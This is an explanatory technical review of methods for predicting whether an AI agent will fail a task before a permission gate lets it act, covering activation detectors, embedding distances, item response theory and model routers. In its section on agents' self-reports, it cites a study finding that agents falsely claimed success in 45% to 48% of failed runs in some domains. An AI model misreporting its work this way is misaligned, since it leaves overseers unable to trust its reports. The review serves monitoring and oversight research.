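Part of the advantage comes from length, since failed runs tend to be longer. Correcting for length lowers the activations' AUROC to 0.679. On failures with no tool error, their AUROC is 0.624. The text embedding's AUROC was 0.805 in earlier runs where GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.547 when an open model did. A text-based score can therefore change with the way customers write, even if the agent stays the same.

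These results don't show that the activations reveal unfamiliar tasks. All the runs came from the same two domains, and only 64 of the 660 succeeded. In most failures the agent stopped before finishing, which is a different problem from confidently doing the wrong thing. On school mathematics problems, where failures were confident wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.733 and 0.809 for two other models but 0.63 for a third, slightly below the text embedding's. Naagarajan and Streif say that each deployment needs its own reference set, because a set from one domain doesn't transfer cleanly to another and is no longer valid when the agent changes.

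Any such detector is less useful when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that a detector with false alarms on 10% of successful runs has a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail, and 0.06 if 1% fail. At the invented team's 1% failure rate, the detector would raise about 105 alarms in 1,000 runs. About 6 of those would be real failures, and it would miss another 4. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first.

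The method also needs a finished run, which a permission gate doesn't have when it decides. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) distinguishes a hard task from a run that is going wrong. As background, it reports that a predictor using only task properties known in advance reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. That is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent as it works, so some of those systems may mainly be recognising hard tasks. This is encouraging for a gate, but results on held-out problems from a single benchmark are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work.

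Unfamiliar tools can also cause failures that a specialised detector isn't designed to catch. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a separate critic to check an agent's tool calls for arguments with no basis in the request or the tool's specification. In tests on tools outside the original benchmark, only 27% of the failed runs contained the kind of error the critic can detect. In most of the others, the agent invented tools, refused to make necessary calls or formatted them wrongly. About 2% of runs succeeded, whether or not the critic intervened.

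### What agents say about their own work

An agent could also report that a task is unfamiliar or that it has failed. Self-ratings of skill were mostly poor predictors in Ren and colleagues' study, and reports made after a task are also unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 1,879 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. In some τ²-bench domains, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failed runs. In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer also has tools, the figure was only 3%.

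Advani tried five language models as judges of an agent's runs, with five styles of prompt, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on, and 0.95 on AppWorld. At the same alarm rate, it found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge.

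Such a detector also needs a finished run. The hypothetical team could therefore use it only after running trial migrations on a copy of the database, to choose which results an engineer should check first.

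## Do distances between task embeddings predict success?

An OOD detector scores how unusual a task is, but it doesn't use the agent's results on similar tasks. A permission gate can also use those results, predicting success if the agent succeeded at the recorded tasks most like the new one. Software usually measures similarity by comparing *embeddings*, vectors that a neural network computes from the text of each task. Some routers use the same calculation to choose between models.

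### From a request to a prediction

The invented team could apply the method in four steps:

1. Choose the text to embed. This could be the request alone, or the request together with a description of the tools and the environment.
2. Run an embedding model on this text for all 600 recorded tasks and for the new one. Each task becomes a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers.
3. Measure the distance from the new vector to each recorded one. The usual choice is the *cosine distance*, 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which depends on the directions of the vectors but not on their lengths.
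4. Turn the recorded outcomes into a prediction. The *k-nearest-neighbours* method (kNN) averages the outcomes of the *k* closest tasks. Alternatively, the team can train a predictor on all the vectors and outcomes.

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Two vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

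If the five tasks closest to the migration are configuration changes and the agent failed one of them, kNN predicts an 80% chance of success. Such predictions will be rare because the record contains so few failures. With *k* = 5, a typical run is among the five nearest neighbours of five other runs, so the 6 failures affect the predictions for about 30 runs. For the other 570 or so, kNN predicts a 100% chance of success. With a larger *k*, each failure affects more predictions, but the predictions for all tasks approach the overall success rate of 99%.

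### Is distance enough by itself?

The simplest version of the method uses only the nearest recorded task. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tests this version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The paper's model, a small vision network, represents each puzzle as a vector of 512 numbers. It learns the vector by trying to solve the example pairs, so the vector should reflect the rule more than the puzzle's appearance.

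Deliège and colleagues compared 400 test puzzles with 400 training puzzles. For the 10% of test puzzles closest to a training puzzle, the model's success or failure often matched its result on that training puzzle. The model also often failed test puzzles that were very far from the training puzzles. For most puzzles, though, distance to the nearest training puzzle did not reliably predict success, and kNN and trained classifiers found no strong signal either. The researchers suspect that many test puzzles follow rules unlike any in the training set, but they can't confirm this because the rules are not labelled.

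They therefore built a set of puzzles with known rules. Each rule moves a single coloured cell by up to five cells horizontally and up to five vertically, which gives 121 possible moves. They trained the model on some moves and tested it on others, where it could adjust only the vector. Success depended strongly on how many training moves shared the new move's horizontal part and how many shared its vertical part. The model usually succeeded once there were at least two of each.

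After training on moves of one and three cells to the right, the model could not produce a move of four, even though four is next to three. Similarly, a migration could be close to many configuration changes and still require something the record never covers, such as a connection to the live database. The team might learn more by counting how often each component of the migration occurs in the record than by measuring a single overall distance. However, a small network trained only on puzzles may generalise more rigidly than an agent built on a large language model.

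### Predicting difficulty instead

A trained predictor can learn which differences between tasks affect success. Several recent predictors rely on *item response theory* (IRT), a method from the study of exams. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose the team's agent has an ability of 2. On a configuration change with difficulty −1, its chance of success is σ(3), or 95%. On a migration with difficulty 1, it is σ(1), or 73%.

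Estimating these numbers requires results from many agents on the same tasks, but the team's record covers only one. The formula also assumes all agents find the same tasks hard. If the migration has a higher β than the configuration change, every agent is more likely to fail it, so the model can't represent an agent that is unusually good at migrations. It predicts how hard a task is for agents in general, which may differ from how hard it is for the one agent the gate controls.

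A new task has no results from which to estimate β, so the predictor has to estimate it from a vector *f* of the task's features:

β̂ = *w* · *f* + *b*.

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the squared error on tasks of known difficulty, plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, which is especially likely when an embedding has more numbers than there are tasks. Ridge regression can give a weight near zero to features that don't affect difficulty, such as a ticket prefix, whereas in cosine distance the embedding model fixes how much each feature counts.

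The features can come from an embedding or from a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria on which a language model grades each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a rubric with 18 scales, most of them for kinds of reasoning or knowledge. One scale, atypicality, measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model they studied.

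On familiar kinds of questions, the rubric separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included embeddings and fine-tuned language models. It did substantially better than they did on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the scales keeping the same meaning across benchmarks, which makes a predictor less likely to learn patterns specific to one benchmark. The tests used questions with text answers, so the result may not hold for agents that use tools.

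### Coding agents on new tasks and new benchmarks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of features on coding agents, using public results from four benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, agents fix real issues in software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they work at a command line. In GSO, they must speed up programs to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

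The researchers fitted IRT to the results, then used ridge regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. The embeddings came from a 32-billion-parameter language model, the best of 17 they tried. For the rubric, Claude Opus 4.6 graded 12 features of each task, and GPT-5.4 explored the code repository to grade 3 more. The table gives the AUROC on tasks held out at random from each benchmark.

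| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Rubric | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Embedding and rubric | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones, so it shows the best this approach could achieve.

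A harder test is to train on three benchmarks and predict results on the fourth:

| Predictor | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's average success rate | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Rubric | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and rubric | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The rubric's AUROC is 0.047 lower on SWE-bench Pro than in the easier test and 0.035 lower on GSO. But the baselines fall by more than 0.08, so part of the rubric's loss may come from having less information about the agents, not from poorer assessment of the tasks. Adding the embedding to the rubric helps on three of the four familiar benchmarks and hurts on both unseen ones, possibly because the embedding reflects wording specific to a benchmark. SWE-bench Pro is also fairly similar to the training data, which included SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with much the same task format.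 Ge and colleagues call predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate.

Other agents' results on the same task are at least as informative as these features. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, the share of other agents that had solved a task predicted new agents' success on it with an AUROC of 0.852, without any information about the new agents' ability.

### The predictors that read the answer

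The best of these predictors used information that a permission gate lacks. The embedded text included the correct solution, and Claude Opus 4.6 received the solution and the tests even when grading the problem statement. The AUROC of 0.841 that *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites for predictions made before a run also comes from a predictor with this kind of information. The information exists before the run, but a team that already had the solution would not need the agent.

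Ge and colleagues also tested predictors without the solution and tests, again on tasks held out at random:

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding of problem statement | 0.755 | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.776 |
| Rubric, problem statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
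| Rubric, problem statement and repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |

On GSO, all three predictors do slightly worse than using the agent's average success rate as the prediction. GSO requires the agent to nearly match an expert's speed-up, and the problem statement presumably gives little idea of how hard that is. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the problem statement alone is almost as useful as all the information together.

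A gate could use information from the repository, but this adds at most 0.017. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests add another 0.036. Those tests check the specific fix, so a team won't have them until someone has worked out what the fix should do, though it may have tests for its existing code.

### A high AUROC without information about the tasks

The baseline in these tables gives an agent the same score on every task, so it can't help a gate choose among tasks. Its AUROC is still well above 0.5 because the AUROC pools attempts by many agents, and a predictor can score well just by ranking strong agents above weak ones (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*).

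Suppose one agent completes 9 of 10 tasks and another completes 3 of the same 10, and a predictor scores every attempt with the agent's own success rate. The 12 successes and 8 failures form 96 pairs of one success and one failure. In 63 pairs, the success is by the strong agent and the failure by the weak one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 3 pairs, the reverse holds and the ranking is wrong. The remaining 30 pairs each contain two attempts by the same agent, which tie and count as half right. The AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.81. For either agent alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

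In IRT terms, the AUROC is the probability that θ − β̂ is higher for a random success than for a random failure. If β̂ is the same for every task, it cancels out, leaving only the difference in ability. Krsteski and Meyer calculated the result on their own data:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the actual results | 0.937 |
| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
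| One constant for all tasks | 0.715 |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 |

Randomly shuffled difficulties beat chance, but they do worse than giving every task the same difficulty because they partly obscure differences in ability. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty gives 0.806, even though this treats all tasks in a benchmark as equally difficult.

A gate applies to one agent, so the team should calculate the AUROC from that agent's attempts alone. For Ge and colleagues' predictors, the improvement over the baseline is more informative than the AUROC itself. On SWE-bench Verified, embedding the problem statement raises the AUROC by 0.037, from 0.718 to 0.755.

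### Rank correlations on 17 benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer removed the effect of ability by comparing predicted difficulties with those that IRT had fitted to the results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also standardised difficulty within each benchmark, so that identifying a task's benchmark would not improve a predictor's score.

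Their data covered 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation, office work and cybersecurity, and included results from 497 agents. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reasoning trace based on descriptions of the task, the environment and the available actions. The researchers embedded this trace and measured its *entropy*, which is how uncertain another language model was when predicting each next piece of the text.

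| Features | New tasks, familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full set combines the embedding with entropy measurements from five models, the disagreement among those models, and facts about the benchmark and the description's structure.

On an unseen benchmark, the embedding was less useful than the length of the description. But this was a limited test of embeddings. The researchers used only one small embedding model, and they note that a stronger one might change the result. They also embedded the trace instead of the request, and two very different tasks may produce similar-sounding reasoning.

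Even the full set of features transfers unevenly to new benchmarks. In a further comparison, ridge regression on these features ordered pairs of tasks from the same benchmark correctly 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, where chance is 50%. Its correlations were 0.454 and 0.277, somewhat higher than in the main results. But the correlation on unseen benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.259 across benchmarks, so the predictor was probably close to useless on some of them. A random forest, which can learn more complicated patterns, had a higher correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but a lower one on unseen benchmarks (0.130).

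### Learning from one agent's record

The experiment closest to the invented team's situation used the history of a single agent. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had an agent based on GPT-4o-mini save its successful runs. On later tasks, the agent retrieved the saved runs with the smallest cosine distance and used them as examples. This raised its success rate from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, where it answers questions by querying databases.

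The researchers also used the agent's history to predict whether it would succeed at new tasks. They embedded each task's goal and first observation together and trained a random forest on the vectors. On InterCode-SQL, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with 100 training tasks to 0.77 with 800. On Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines elements to make new ones, it rose from 0.50 with 100 tasks to 0.71 with 4,000. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates.

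Each figure describes one agent, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate it. This makes an AUROC of 0.77 here stronger evidence than the 0.755 in Ge and colleagues' pooled results. But it is only evidence about familiar work, because the InterCode-SQL test tasks were a random sample from the same collection as the training tasks.

The number of failures in the record also matters. At success rates of 75% to 79%, 800 tasks contain about 170 to 200 failures, and 100 tasks contain 21 to 25. With 21 to 25 failures, the predictor reached only 0.60. The invented team has 600 runs but only 6 failures, so a predictor would have very few examples of its agent failing.

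### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Most of Ge and colleagues' AUROC of 0.755 for embedded problem statements is the baseline, so it is compatible with a weak signal about individual tasks, as is Krsteski and Meyer's correlation of 0.107. The choice of test tasks also matters. Except for description length, correlations and AUROCs were lower when the researchers held out a whole benchmark than when they held out random tasks. A database migration is closer to a task from a new benchmark, so a team that tests its predictor on a random tenth of its 600 runs will probably overestimate how well it works.

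The remaining difference is in what the researchers embedded. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Johnson and Helm embedded the records of runs by 107 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Embeddings of the raw text mostly reflected which agent, model family and scaffold had produced the run. They then had a language model summarise each run under headings suited to the task, and embedded the summaries. These embeddings kept the information about the task and whether the agent had succeeded, but lost much of the rest. When Johnson and Helm used five runs to estimate an agent's overall success rate, the average error was 9.3 percentage points with the raw text and 6.9 with the summaries.

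The team could try something similar with requests by embedding a summary of which systems a task touches, what permissions it needs and whether anyone can undo it. A request to rename a column in a test database would then no longer look like a request to rename one in the live database. Johnson and Helm's results come from finished runs, so the team would have to check whether summaries written before a run also help.

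Distances between agents may also provide evidence. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 language models by the probabilities they gave to the same recorded actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It predicted each model's success rate from those of its nearest neighbours. The predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.88 in ALFWorld, but at only 0.28 in MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks, where model size alone gave 0.64. The method predicts an agent's average success rate, so it can't identify which tasks the agent will fail.

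### Difficulty that the description leaves out

Sarukkai and colleagues did not try to predict success in ALFWorld. A task there might require an agent to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere, and the difficulty depends heavily on the scene's layout. Neither the goal nor the first observation reveals the layout, so a predictor that uses only these can't tell an easy scene from a hard one.

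Missing information in a request can have the same effect. Krsteski and Meyer predicted roughly average difficulty for one SWE-bench Verified task, but agents succeeded in only 9% of attempts. An OpenAI audit had already flagged the task because its description omitted necessary information. A second task from the audit was easier than predicted, with a 72% success rate. The audit had discussed it as an example of a problem that models had seen in training. These are two selected cases. Comparing predicted and actual difficulty can help find flawed tasks, but it requires results from runs, so a gate can't use it before an agent attempts the task.

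Much more information is available once a run is under way. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) embedded the actions and observations of agents as they worked. For repeated runs of the same task, simple classifiers separated successes from failures with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A predictor that used only the task description would score 0.5, because all runs of a task share one description.

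A gate can recover some of the missing information by inspecting the environment without changing it. Before a migration, it could check the table's size, the number of open connections and the age of the latest backup. Inspections added little to the AUROC in Ge and colleagues' study, but the study ran them in sandboxes with no customers or live data.

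## What does routing between models show about judging competence?

A *router* is a rule for choosing which language model should handle a query. Companies use routers because a cheap model can answer many queries as well as an expensive one. A router has to predict from the query alone how well each model will do, which is close to what the invented team wants to know about its agent. Routing researchers have far more data than the team, because public datasets record how a dozen or so models did on tens of thousands of queries. Researchers can therefore remove all queries of one kind from the record and test whether the router still predicts how models do on them. Most of these queries ask for a single answer from a model without tools, so the results apply only indirectly to agents.

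### How a router chooses

A typical router works in four steps:

1. Collect past queries and record two numbers for each model on each query. These are the reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one (some tasks allow values in between), and the cost *c* in dollars.
2. Turn the new query into a vector.
3. Estimate each model's reward and cost on the new query, for example by averaging its results on the 100 nearest past queries.
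4. Choose the model with the highest estimated utility, *u* = *r* − *λc*.

The cost penalty *λ* sets how much reward a dollar is worth. Suppose a large model answered 90 of the 100 nearest queries correctly at 2 cents each, and a small model answered 80 correctly at 0.1 cents each. With *λ* = 2, the large model's utility is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 and the small model's is about 0.80, so the router picks the large one. With *λ* = 10, the utilities are 0.70 and 0.79, so it picks the small one. The router switches to the small model above *λ* ≈ 5.3, where the large model's extra cost of 1.9 cents per query cancels out its extra 10 percentage points of reward.

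Researchers can test a router without running any model again. They look up the recorded reward and cost of whichever model it picks.

### Routing familiar queries

Simple neighbour methods do well on familiar queries. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared kNN with linear models, neural networks and more elaborate designs on ten text benchmarks. Each router's score was the area under its curve of performance against cost, out of 100. With *k* = 100, kNN averaged 52.7, about halfway between picking models at random (40.4) and always picking the best one (64.9). A linear router scored slightly higher, at 53.1, and the most complex design scored 47.3.

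Li also trained each router on one dataset from a collection called RouterBench and tested it on the others. Every router's score fell, by amounts ranging from 2.6 points for kNN to 6.7 for the worst-affected router. kNN had the highest score on the other datasets, at 73.9, and a random router scores 54.9 on RouterBench. But a router can beat random choice just by favouring models that are good in general, so this comparison doesn't show that the neighbours of an unfamiliar query are informative.

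Li attributes kNN's success to *locality*, the assumption that a model's utility is similar on queries that are close together. This is the smoothness assumption behind the Wasserstein bound. As evidence, Li reports that the farther apart two queries are, the less the models' results on them agree, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 on two datasets. Each correlation comes from pairs of queries within one dataset, so they don't show that locality extends from one kind of task to another.

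Li's theorem also shows when neighbours become too sparse. The number of past queries kNN needs grows with 1/δ^*d*, where δ is how close the neighbours must be and *d* is the number of dimensions in which the queries really vary. Li estimates that *d* is between 2 and 28 for the RouterBench datasets. If δ is 0.1, then 1/δ^*d* is 100 when *d* is 2 and 10²⁸ when *d* is 28.

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a query's nearest neighbours come from its own benchmark, which they call its *family*. They used 34,771 queries from RouterBench, which combines seven benchmarks and 11 models, and 43,887 from SPROUT, which combines six benchmarks and 13 models. In a standard text embedding, 95.5% of a RouterBench query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family, and 97.3% did on SPROUT. Picking past queries at random would give about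 30%.

The neighbours therefore mostly identify which benchmark a query belongs to. A lookup table that picks the best model for each family achieved about three quarters of kNN's improvement over the best single model. When the table also used finer groups such as school subjects, kNN's average utility was only 0.005 to 0.007 higher.

Within such a group on RouterBench, the distance between queries was little help in predicting difficulty. Torti and colleagues measured a query's difficulty by the share of models that solved it. On average, this share differed by 0.246 between a query and its ten nearest neighbours in the same group, and by 0.257 between the query and the group as a whole. The gap between the two figures was wider on SPROUT (0.186 against 0.247), though this may reflect finer groups that nobody had labelled. If the team's embedding behaves like the one on RouterBench, the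 team can use it to recognise a configuration change, but it won't help much in telling an easy one from a hard one.

### Removing a whole family

Torti and colleagues then removed each family from the record in turn and routed its queries using only the other families. A single remaining family now supplied 78% of a query's neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. With these neighbours, kNN did no better than always using the model that had done best on the remaining families.

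The family that supplied the most neighbours was usually not the most informative one. For each missing family and each of 13 cost penalties, the researchers checked which remaining family best predicted the differences in utility between models. On RouterBench, that family also supplied the most neighbours in 7 of 91 cases, compared with about 15 expected from picking one of the six remaining families at random. On SPROUT, it did so in 21 of 78 cases, compared with about 16 expected from a random pick. The cases are not independent, because the 13 penalties use the same queries, but they provide little support for trusting the family with the most neighbours.

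A different representation worked better. Torti and colleagues passed each query through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and used the vector of internal numbers at the last token of the input. This *hidden state* is available before the model writes any answer. The table shows the average utility over the 13 cost penalties when the query's family is missing from the record.

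| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| kNN, text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| kNN, text embedding, neighbours with the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| kNN, hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation, text embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

Part of the improvement comes from finding neighbours with the same answer format as the query (multiple-choice or written). On RouterBench, 76% of neighbours had the same format with text embeddings, and 99.9% did with hidden states. On SPROUT, the share rose from 59% to 90%. For example, the text embedding placed GSM8K's school mathematics problems near MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, while the hidden states placed them near programming tasks and open-ended conversations, which also need written answers. kNN's utility on GSM8K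 rose from 0.41 to 0.57, which accounts for most of the overall gain on RouterBench.

Restricting the text embedding's neighbours to those with the same format recovered most of the gain on RouterBench but only about a quarter of it on SPROUT. The restriction also changes which families the neighbours can come from, so format may not be the only cause. Torti and colleagues do not explain the rest of the gain.

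The researchers' own method, *Family Adaptation*, trains a classifier to estimate how much a query looks like each known family, then averages the families' results, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Torti and colleagues note that UniRoute, an earlier router by Jitkrittum and colleagues, similarly combines estimates of how well each model does on clusters of queries.

The invented team could do the same. If a classifier rated the migration as 70% configuration change, 20% test repair and 10% dependency update, the estimated failure rate would be 0.7 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or about 5%. Such an average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in the record, however unusual the request is, so it would be too low for a migration that is riskier than every kind of task the agent has attempted.

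### When only success counts

The utilities in the table combine reward and cost, but the team's gate needs only the reward. Torti and colleagues separated the two by replacing one set of kNN estimates at a time with estimates from the hidden states. On RouterBench, replacing only the cost estimates raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while replacing only the reward estimates raised it to 0.6754. Most of the gain on RouterBench therefore came from predicting cost, presumably because written answers are longer. On SPROUT, the reward estimates mattered more.

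When the cost penalty is zero, the router picks a model based only on how likely it is to succeed. None of the routers beat the best single model on missing families in this setting. On RouterBench, the best single model scored 0.792, kNN with text embeddings 0.790, and kNN with hidden states 0.785. On SPROUT, the best single model scored 0.845, kNN with text embeddings 0.804, and kNN with hidden states 0.824. Choosing the best model for every query in hindsight would have scored 0.919 on RouterBench and 0.977 on SPROUT.

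Torti and colleagues point out that a router can beat the best model only by finding queries that the best model fails and a generally weaker model solves. They had only one recorded answer from each model for each query, so some of these cases may be luck that no router could predict, which would make the hindsight scores too high as a target. Still, the result means that similarity to past queries gave no usable sign of where the best model would fail and another would succeed.

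The experiment closest to the team's question is in the paper's appendix. The researchers measured the mean squared error between predicted and actual rewards, again using only queries from families missing from the record. If the predicted chance of success is 90%, the squared error is 0.01 when the model succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

| Prediction of a model's reward | RouterBench | SPROUT |
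|---|---|---|
| The model's average over all past queries | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| Average over 100 neighbours, text embedding | 0.206 | 0.207 |
| Average over 100 neighbours, hidden state | 0.178 | 0.161 |

On unfamiliar kinds of query, predictions from the text neighbours were less accurate than the plain average, which ignores the query. If the same held for the invented team, the agent's overall success rate would be a more accurate forecast for a migration than its average on the most similar requests. Predictions from the hidden states were more accurate than the plain average, but their error was only 6% lower on RouterBench and 16% lower on SPROUT.

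These figures are averages over models that are now old. RouterBench includes versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2 from 2023, and SPROUT includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also tested only one main text embedding and one source of hidden states for routing, so a better text embedding might close some of the gap.

### An easy shift and a hard one

Routers based on hidden states don't always do much worse on new kinds of query. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called SharedTrunkNet to predict from an open model's hidden states whether each of several other models will answer correctly. The other models can be closed ones, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Unlike the activation-based detector of Naagarajan and Streif, the method doesn't require running the model it makes predictions about.

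On familiar benchmarks, the best version of the router worked well. In a set of 11 large models, the strongest model answered 65.4% of the queries correctly, and routing raised this by 10.9 percentage points. The gain was only 1.2 points in a mixed set of nine models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models in the mixed set gave equally good answers more often, and all nine were right on 52.5% of the queries, so there was less to gain from choosing between them.

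The researchers tested two kinds of shift with the mixed set. In the milder one, they trained the routers on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested them on humanities and social science questions from it. In the harder one, they left all of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, out of the training data and tested the routers on it. The losses below are in percentage points, compared with the same type of router trained on data that also covered the test area.

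| Router | Loss on new subjects | Loss on Humanity's Last Exam | AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.74 | 11.43 | 0.637 |
| kNN, text embedding | 0.43 | 6.37 | 0.542 |
| Separate text-based network for each model | 0.40 | 26.20 | 0.554 |
| One text-based network for all models | 1.26 | 12.08 | 0.548 |
| Graph network | 5.68 | 17.06 | 0.548 |

Under the milder shift, two of the text-based routers lost less than SharedTrunkNet's 0.74 points, according to Varshney and colleagues' table, although they describe SharedTrunkNet's loss as the smallest. A small loss doesn't always mean a router is good. On Humanity's Last Exam, kNN lost only 6.4 points, falling from 29.8% to 23.4%, because its accuracy was already low. SharedTrunkNet fell further, from 44.3% to 32.9%, but was still more accurate than kNN.

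The new subjects were probably easier to route for two reasons. First, the questions came from the same exam and had the same answer format, so the routers stayed within what Torti and colleagues would call a single family. Second, a router could often pick the wrong model without losing much accuracy. SharedTrunkNet reached about 89% accuracy on these questions when its training data covered them, so most of the models it might choose were probably right most of the time. That accuracy helps the people who pay for the models, but it doesn't show that the router can recognise the questions its chosen model gets wrong.

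Varshney and colleagues calculated AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam separately for each model and then averaged the results, so differences in ability between models can't inflate the figures. The text-based routers scored close to chance, and SharedTrunkNet scored 0.637, which is a weak signal. SharedTrunkNet averaged 0.88 on familiar benchmarks, but part of that may come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to, since the test mixed expert-level questions with much easier ones.

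Torti and colleagues also tested SharedTrunkNet, adapted to predict utility. With families missing from the record, it scored 0.695 on RouterBench, lower than their kNN on hidden states, and 0.783 on SPROUT, higher than the kNN. The more complex network therefore had no consistent advantage on unfamiliar families.

Another approach describes what a query demands. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) replaces the query's embedding with a model's answers to 16 fixed questions, such as how much exactness the query requires and whether it needs outside knowledge. The system keeps the probability of each possible answer, which gives 40 numbers per query, and a second predictor learns how well each model does on queries with that profile.

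On 15 familiar datasets with 20 models, this router was 72.6% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the best single model. Asking the first model to choose directly between anonymous descriptions of the candidates worked less well. Adding a question about reversibility wouldn't help the team yet, because its record has no irreversible changes, so there is no way to learn from it how much the answer matters.

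### Why a good router can be a bad gate

A router only has to rank the models correctly, but a gate needs an accurate estimate of how likely the chosen model is to fail. In this example, either of two models could carry out a configuration change or a migration, and the gate permits a task if the predicted failure rate is at most 10%.

| Task | True failure rates (A, B) | Predicted failure rates (A, B) | Router's choice | Gate's decision |
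|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | A | Permit |
| Migration | 60%, 80% | 2%, 4% | A | Permit |

The router chooses correctly both times because model A is better at both tasks. For the migration, though, the predictions are badly wrong, and the gate permits a task that A will probably fail. If the team sends 100 migrations to A, it can expect 60 failures, but sending some or all of them to B would not have reduced the failures on average.

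The reason is simple. Suppose a predictor's estimate of the reward is

*r̂*(*x*, *m*) = *r*(*x*, *m*) + *b*(*x*),

where *r*(*x*, *m*) is now the true chance that model *m* succeeds at task *x*, and *b*(*x*) is an error that depends on the task but not on the model. The same *b*(*x*) appears in every model's estimate, so it never changes which one is highest. A predictor can therefore be completely wrong about how hard a task is and still route perfectly. Torti and colleagues remove this common part on purpose when they check which family best predicts the differences between models. For a gate that controls one agent, the common part is most of what matters.

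Conversely, a predictor that captures each task's difficulty exactly, but gives every model the same estimate on a given task, could be an excellent gate and would be useless as a router.

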